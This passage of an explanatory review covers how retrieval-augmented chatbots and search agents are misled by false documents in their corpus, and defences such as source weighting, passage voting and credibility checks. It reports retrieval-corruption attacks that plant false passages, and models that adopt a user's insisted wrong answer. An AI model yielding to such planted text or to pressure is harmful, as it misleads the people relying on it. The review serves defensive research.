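The failure rates above depend heavily on the questions the testers chose. NPR used known propaganda, Podqi asked about brands, and about half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport. Their results (7%, 4% to 15%, and 11%) also measure different things, so they cannot show which kind of product is most reliable or how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

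The products also change. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that the ten most popular chatbots gave false information in a third of their answers in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. The much lower rate in NPR's 2026 test suggests improvement, but the questions, chatbots and scoring also differed. Axios reports that web search had improved some answers by 2025 but had also made chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news, for which few corrections exist. A company can change the model, the search engine or the ranking at any time, so outside testers often cannot tell which of these caused a different result.

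The largest gap is the missing record of what the system retrieved. A tester sees the answer and its citations, but usually not the pages the model read without citing or the pages the search failed to return, so nobody can calculate exposure and adoption separately. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recommend recording the queries, the ranked results, the versions of the pages opened, the exact passages given to the model, the reason the search ended and the final answer. Researchers can collect these records when they run a search agent, a model that searches repeatedly, on a fixed corpus.

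### Search agents given one false document

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests what happens when a search agent can find both a false statement and the evidence against it. The researchers wrote 100 tasks and added the relevant documents to the BrowseComp-Plus corpus. In one task, the agent had to identify the supplier that had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document named the supplier, but an agent could work out the answer from certificates and delivery records. A second set of records led to the same answer. The researchers also added a trade-publication review that named the wrong supplier.

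The table shows results, in percent, for the four models that solved most of the tasks without the false document. The last column covers only the tasks that each model had solved without that document.

| Model | Correct without false document | Correct with false document | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
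| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |

When the corpus contained the false document, the GPT-5.4 agent retrieved it on all 100 tasks, along with at least one true record each time. The agent averaged 4.5 searches per task, compared with 7.1 without the false document, and found a complete set of records on 16% of tasks, down from 45%. It apparently stopped searching once it had a direct answer.

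When the researchers put all the records and the false document into the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly, which shows that it could use the true records when it had them. In two of the three search records the researchers examined in detail, the model gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved evidence that disproved it, so stopping too early does not explain every failure.

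The type of source mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84.0% of its solved tasks when the document was a trade review. The rate was 82.7% for an official audit report and still 54.3% for an anonymous forum post with hedged wording.

These results are much worse than those in NPR's test, probably in part because the true evidence took a different form. A fact check states directly that a narrative is false, whereas an agent in *DRNOISE* had to combine several records to discover the error. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12% to 63%. A false web page is therefore likely to do more harm when nobody has published a direct correction.

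### Recovering from an earlier error

A false answer can persist even when no page is false, because the model's own earlier answer stays in the conversation. Pagadala and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus rather than the live web. They asked four open models questions without documents and recorded the wrong answers. Then they asked each question again, with the wrong answer in the conversation and passages containing the correct one in the prompt. The wrong answer appeared either as a confident statement by the model or as a claim that the user insisted was right.

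The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the same passages and no wrong answer.

| Model | Model's own confident answer | User insists on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the models corrected their own confident errors and did almost as well as if they had never made them. Nemotron often repeated its error, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3% when the user insisted. Under the same pressure, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

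The researchers also tested Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents that had to find the evidence themselves. Putting a wrong answer in the conversation raised the share of responses that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. An outside tester would have seen the same kind of error from both models, but the search records suggest different causes. In eight of the ten cases in which Qwen3.5 repeated the error, its search had returned a page with the correct answer, but it opened that page in only three. Nemotron's search did not return such a page in any of its 21 cases.

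When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of pages containing the answer that the agents' searches found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions per model, the researchers placed a page with the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents still opened a page with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy over unaided search by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 points for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less partly because, in 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer, even though it had the decisive passage from the start.

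## Ways to limit the effect of corpus errors

Developers can repair the corpus, which removes the error for every later question. They can also change retrieval so that the reader is less likely to see the error, or change the reader or its prompt so that the reader is less likely to use the error in its answer. These last two methods have to work again on each question, but they also help with a corpus that the developer cannot edit, such as the web.

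### Repairing the corpus

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE, an agent that Semnani and colleagues built to find contradictions. A browser extension highlighted suspect claims and linked to the conflicting passages. Each editor spent 30 minutes on one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the extension. The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several contradictions, so ordinary articles would yield fewer.

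CLAIRE cannot replace the editors. It ranked the contradicted fact higher in only 75.1% of test pairs (a measure called AUROC), and a much simpler system, which searched once and prompted a model to judge the fact, reached 73.0%. CLAIRE often confuses people who have the same name, and it flags harmless differences such as rounded numbers. People confirmed only about half of its flags in the random sample of Wikipedia facts.

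Checking the flags is slow, since the people who labelled facts for the researchers spent 6.5 minutes on each. The study's estimates imply that Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts. If CLAIRE flagged them at the same rate as in the sample, it would produce about 150 million flags, which would take about 16 million hours to check at that pace. A developer would do better to start with the documents that users' questions retrieve most often.

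Editors still have to consult the original sources to see which side is wrong, and errors that no other passage contradicts stay hidden.

Removing near-duplicates leaves more room for other evidence, but it can also remove correct information. Two versions of a company policy that differ in one number look like duplicates, and deleting the correct one leaves only the version with the error.

A developer can remove retracted research by matching each paper's identifier against a list of retractions and deleting the matches from both the files and the index. It is better to label expired documents than to delete them, because someone may ask about last year's prices. Neither step finds incorrect documents that nobody has retracted or replaced.

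### Weighting sources by reliability

A standard retriever searches all documents together, regardless of who published them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, handle each source separately, whether it is a news site or a single social media account. For each source, the language model answers the question using that source's three most relevant documents, or replies that it doesn't know. The system then chooses an answer by a vote that gives more weight to reliable sources.

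The system estimates reliability from a set of practice questions, without knowing the right answers:

1. It gives every source the same weight and takes a vote on each question.
2. It treats the winning answers as correct and computes the share of each source's answers that match them.
3. It turns these shares into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights stop changing.

With *N* sources, a share *ŵ*ᵢ becomes the weight

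$$v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$$

A source that matches the vote on only one question in *N* gets a weight of zero, and a source that matches it less often gets a negative weight.

The estimate depends on how the unreliable sources err. In the invented example below, two of five sources are always right and three are always wrong.

| | The three give different wrong answers | The three give the same wrong answer |
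|---|---|---|
| First vote | True answer 2, each false answer 1 | False answer 3, true answer 2 |
| Estimated reliability of the two accurate sources | 100% | 0% |
| Estimated reliability of the three inaccurate sources | 0% | 100% |
| Second vote | True answer 8, each false answer −1 | False answer 12, true answer −2 |

When the inaccurate sources agree, the system learns to trust exactly the wrong ones, and repeating the vote only makes it more certain.

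Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated sources. Reliable sources gave true information 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B as the reader.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 |
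| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 |

With one unreliable source, the weighted vote did no better than an equal vote. With seven, it scored 23 points higher than the equal vote and matched a vote that used the true reliabilities.

That success was due in large part to the design. When an unreliable source was wrong, it picked one of nine false answers at random. The unreliable sources therefore gave each false answer about 10% of the time, as often as the true one, and their votes largely cancelled out. Real falsehoods often spread from one site to another, which is closer to the right-hand column of the invented example.

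With 1,000 sources, querying every one took about 627,000 tokens per question. Querying them from most to least reliable and stopping once four had answered cut this to about 5,400 tokens, but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.175 and 0.539 for two politicians and 0.660 for an account on X that shares breaking news. The true figures, based on fact checks, were 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so the search results may have included published verdicts on them. Specialised topics have fewer sources to compare.

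Weighting cannot catch an occasional mistake in a reliable source. It also does nothing for a corpus with a single publisher.

### Judging passages before the reader sees them

Corrective RAG (2024) adds a small model that scores each retrieved passage's relevance to the question from −1 to 1. Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the method from free components and describes it in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*.

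| Passage scores | What the system does |
|---|---|
| At least one above 0.59 | Cuts the passages into pieces of three sentences, drops those below −0.5 and keeps the best five |
| All below −0.99 | Discards the passages and searches the web |
| Anything else | Combines the passages with web results |

On 1,385 PopQA questions about little-known subjects, the rebuilt system raised accuracy from 51.4% to 54.4%, close to the original's 54.9%. Part of the gain may come from having more text to choose from, because the comparison system read only the top passage. The rebuilt system reached 54.4% without any web search. Adding a Wikipedia search lowered accuracy to 53.2%, though it helped with the questions in the last row of the table. All these figures come from a single run.

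Yalavarthi examined nine scores in detail and found that the small model mainly checks whether the names in the question appear in the passage. It gave a low score to a correct passage about who directed *Titanic*, probably because its training data contained few film titles. On questions about people's religion, it usually rated at least one passage highly, but only 5.0% of the answers were right. A false passage about the right person would easily pass this check, so the method mostly protects against irrelevant text.

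### Answering from each passage separately

When all the retrieved passages share one prompt, a single false passage can change the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the language model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it combines them by a simple vote.

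Suppose again that a bridge opened in 1932, and that the retriever returns five passages.

| What the five passages give | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One false passage, four true | 1932: 4, 1931: 1 | Right |
| Three false passages that agree, two true | 1931: 3, 1932: 2 | Wrong |
| Three false passages that disagree, two true | 1932: 2, and 1929, 1931 and 1935: 1 each | Right |
| One false passage, one true, three without a date | 1932: 1, 1931: 1 | Tie |

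The tie shows that true passages have to outnumber false ones among the passages that answer the question, and not just among all five.

Voting can also guarantee that a limited number of false passages won't change the answer. Suppose an attacker can add *k′* false passages to a list of *k*, pushing out the *k′* lowest-ranked ones. If the leading answer from the remaining *k* − *k′* passages is ahead by more than *k′* votes, the false passages cannot overturn it, whatever they contain. The lead is at most *k* − *k′* votes, even if all the remaining passages agree, so the guarantee is impossible once half of the passages are false. With five passages, it can cover at most two false ones.

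Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG therefore counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords, and has the model answer from the remaining ones alone. Under the study's settings, a keyword must appear in at least two of ten answers, but one is enough when there are five or fewer, so keywords from a single false answer reach the final prompt.

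The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages from Google. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current events. The last column gives the share of questions answered correctly no matter what one false passage contains. For biographies, the figures are a language model's ratings out of 100.

| Task | One prompt, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
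| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Natural Questions | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Writing a biography | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The guarantee covers the worst possible passage. Against passages written by an existing attack method, RobustRAG's accuracy on short RealtimeQA answers stayed at 64%, while the single prompt's fell to 9%. Each question set had only 100 questions, so the differences of one to three points without an attack could easily be due to chance. The loss on biographies is larger, probably because a list of keywords leaves out most of what a paragraph needs. In tests with another small model, Mistral 7B, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as a single prompt.

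Answering from each passage separately fails when a question needs facts from several passages. For example, finding the birth year of the director of *Parasite* may require one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another that gives his birth year. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. Another option is to group passages, which recovered a seven-point loss in one test but weakened the guarantee, because one false passage then spoils a whole group.

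### Using the model's knowledge as a check

A model's parametric knowledge can serve as another source. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) has the model write a passage from this knowledge if it includes reliable information about the question. The model then sorts this passage and the retrieved ones into groups whose passages agree, proposes an answer for each group, and chooses the most reliable answer.

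When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model generated a passage that named Zachary Levi. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and the model answered Lee.

The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 questions with ten Google results each. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 55.5 | 61.7 |
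| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Large | 51.1 | 54.7 | 59.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 40.2 | 48.3 | 51.3 |

On 19.2% of the questions, Claude was right either from memory or with retrieval, but not both. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these cases and the answer with retrieval in 52.6%, so always trusting either one would fail about half the time. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of these cases and used less than 5% more tokens than ordinary retrieval.

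Astute RAG helps little with private documents or recent events, because the model has no memory of them to compare with the retrieved text. It also looks for one best answer, which is wrong for ambiguous questions. The RAMDocs study, by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed Astute RAG), tested the method on AmbigDocs, where a good answer covers several people or things with the same name. GPT-4o mini scored 51.5% with ordinary retrieval and 15.0% with Astute RAG.

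Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, apply a similar check to single facts. A language model breaks each document into statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Another model rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10. It should give a low rating to the claim that Albert Einstein was the first recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics, because both the person and the prize are real but the relation is false. The system ranks statements by

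$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{relevance} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{credibility}$$

and links the best ones into a chain of reasoning, from which the reader answers. The best value of α was 0.4, which gives credibility slightly more weight than relevance.

The tests used questions that require several linked facts, with one false document added for each. The table shows exact match scores for Llama 3 8B.

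| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Dropping documents that a model rates as unreliable | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG with a model's ratings | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG with "ideal" ratings | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

Most of the recovery on HotPotQA came from having credibility ratings at all, since dropping suspect documents did almost as well there as ReliableRAG. The chains helped more on the other two datasets. The 10 to 16 point gap between the last two rows shows how much the results depend on the quality of the ratings. The rating model judges mainly from what it learned in training, so it is least dependable on obscure or recent facts, which the reader model also knows least about.

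### Training, abstention and warnings

Developers can train the model that reads the retrieved passages on flawed ones. Self-RAG, for example, learned to judge whether each passage is relevant and supports its answer. In a simulation by Hwang and colleagues, Self-RAG scored 74.4% on Natural Questions when one of nine sources was unreliable, compared with 56.0% for ordinary retrieval with a model without this training. When seven of the nine were unreliable, the scores were 30.2% and 16.8%. Self-RAG also decides when to retrieve, so the training in judging passages may not explain the whole gain.

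Jiang and colleagues report less encouraging results. With one false document per question, Self-RAG scored 18.3 on HotPotQA, no better than the untrained readers. A model trained by reinforcement learning to balance passages against its own knowledge scored 26.8. These models have different starting points, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to training alone. Training also requires computing power and suitable examples, and a reader that learns to resist false passages may also reject true corrections.

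Abstention works well against missing information but poorly against false information. Hwang and colleagues used a filter that replaces an answer with "I don't know" unless the retrieved documents support it. The table shows, in percent, how the filter affected Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions.

| Documents retrieved | Response | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Correct answer | 96.4 | 94.3 |
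| Irrelevant | "I don't know" | 50.9 | 91.2 |
| False | The documents' false answer | 75.8 | 71.0 |

The filter lowered accuracy by two points when the documents were true. It stopped most guesses based on irrelevant documents, but it passed most false answers taken from false documents, because those documents supported them.

A system can also show the user that its sources disagree. In the RAMDocs study, Wang and colleagues assign each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debate for up to three rounds, and another copy summarises the result. The summary can include several answers if they concern different people, and can omit an answer if the copy assigned to its document cannot defend it. With Llama 3.3 70B, this method raised accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% on questions with misinformation, and from 54.2% to 58.2% on AmbigDocs.

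On RAMDocs itself, the score rose only from 32.6% to 34.4%. Questions there have 5.5 documents on average, so three full rounds take about 20 calls to the model. The study scored the text of the answers and did not test whether users make better decisions when they see a conflict.

### Whether true passages are in the majority

Voting methods work only when true answers outnumber false ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable assumption for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. They add that if false passages outnumbered useful ones, even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone.

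Voting across passages tolerates fewer false passages than the length of the list suggests. In the Google results collected for *Astute RAG*, about 70% of passages did not contain the right answer, so a list of ten has about three useful passages on average, and three false ones that agree are enough to tie the vote. On the same results, with no planted falsehoods, RobustRAG scored below ordinary retrieval for three of the four models. The largest drop was for Gemini, from 53.7% to 45.6%, partly because it often refused to answer.

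Performance also falls as false sources accumulate. In a simulation by Hwang and colleagues, RobustRAG scored 67.6% and ordinary retrieval 61.2% when one of nine sources was unreliable. The two methods were level with four unreliable sources, and with seven RobustRAG fell behind, at 20.1% compared with 29.4%. Astute RAG uses the model's own knowledge, but its accuracy still fell by 46%, as much as that of ordinary retrieval, in the RAMDocs test that added up to three documents supporting the same false answer.

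Most sources can be wrong even without an attacker. After a country changes its president, most existing pages still name the old one, so a vote favours the outdated answer. If one of the practice questions asked who the president is, the method of Hwang and colleagues would also lower the weight of the first source to report the change.

Recognising reliable sources helps only if each source has a track record. A new website has none, and a company's own documents may all share one source name. Weighting sources also can't resolve the conflict over Lúcio Costa's age, because both of the conflicting articles are in Wikipedia.
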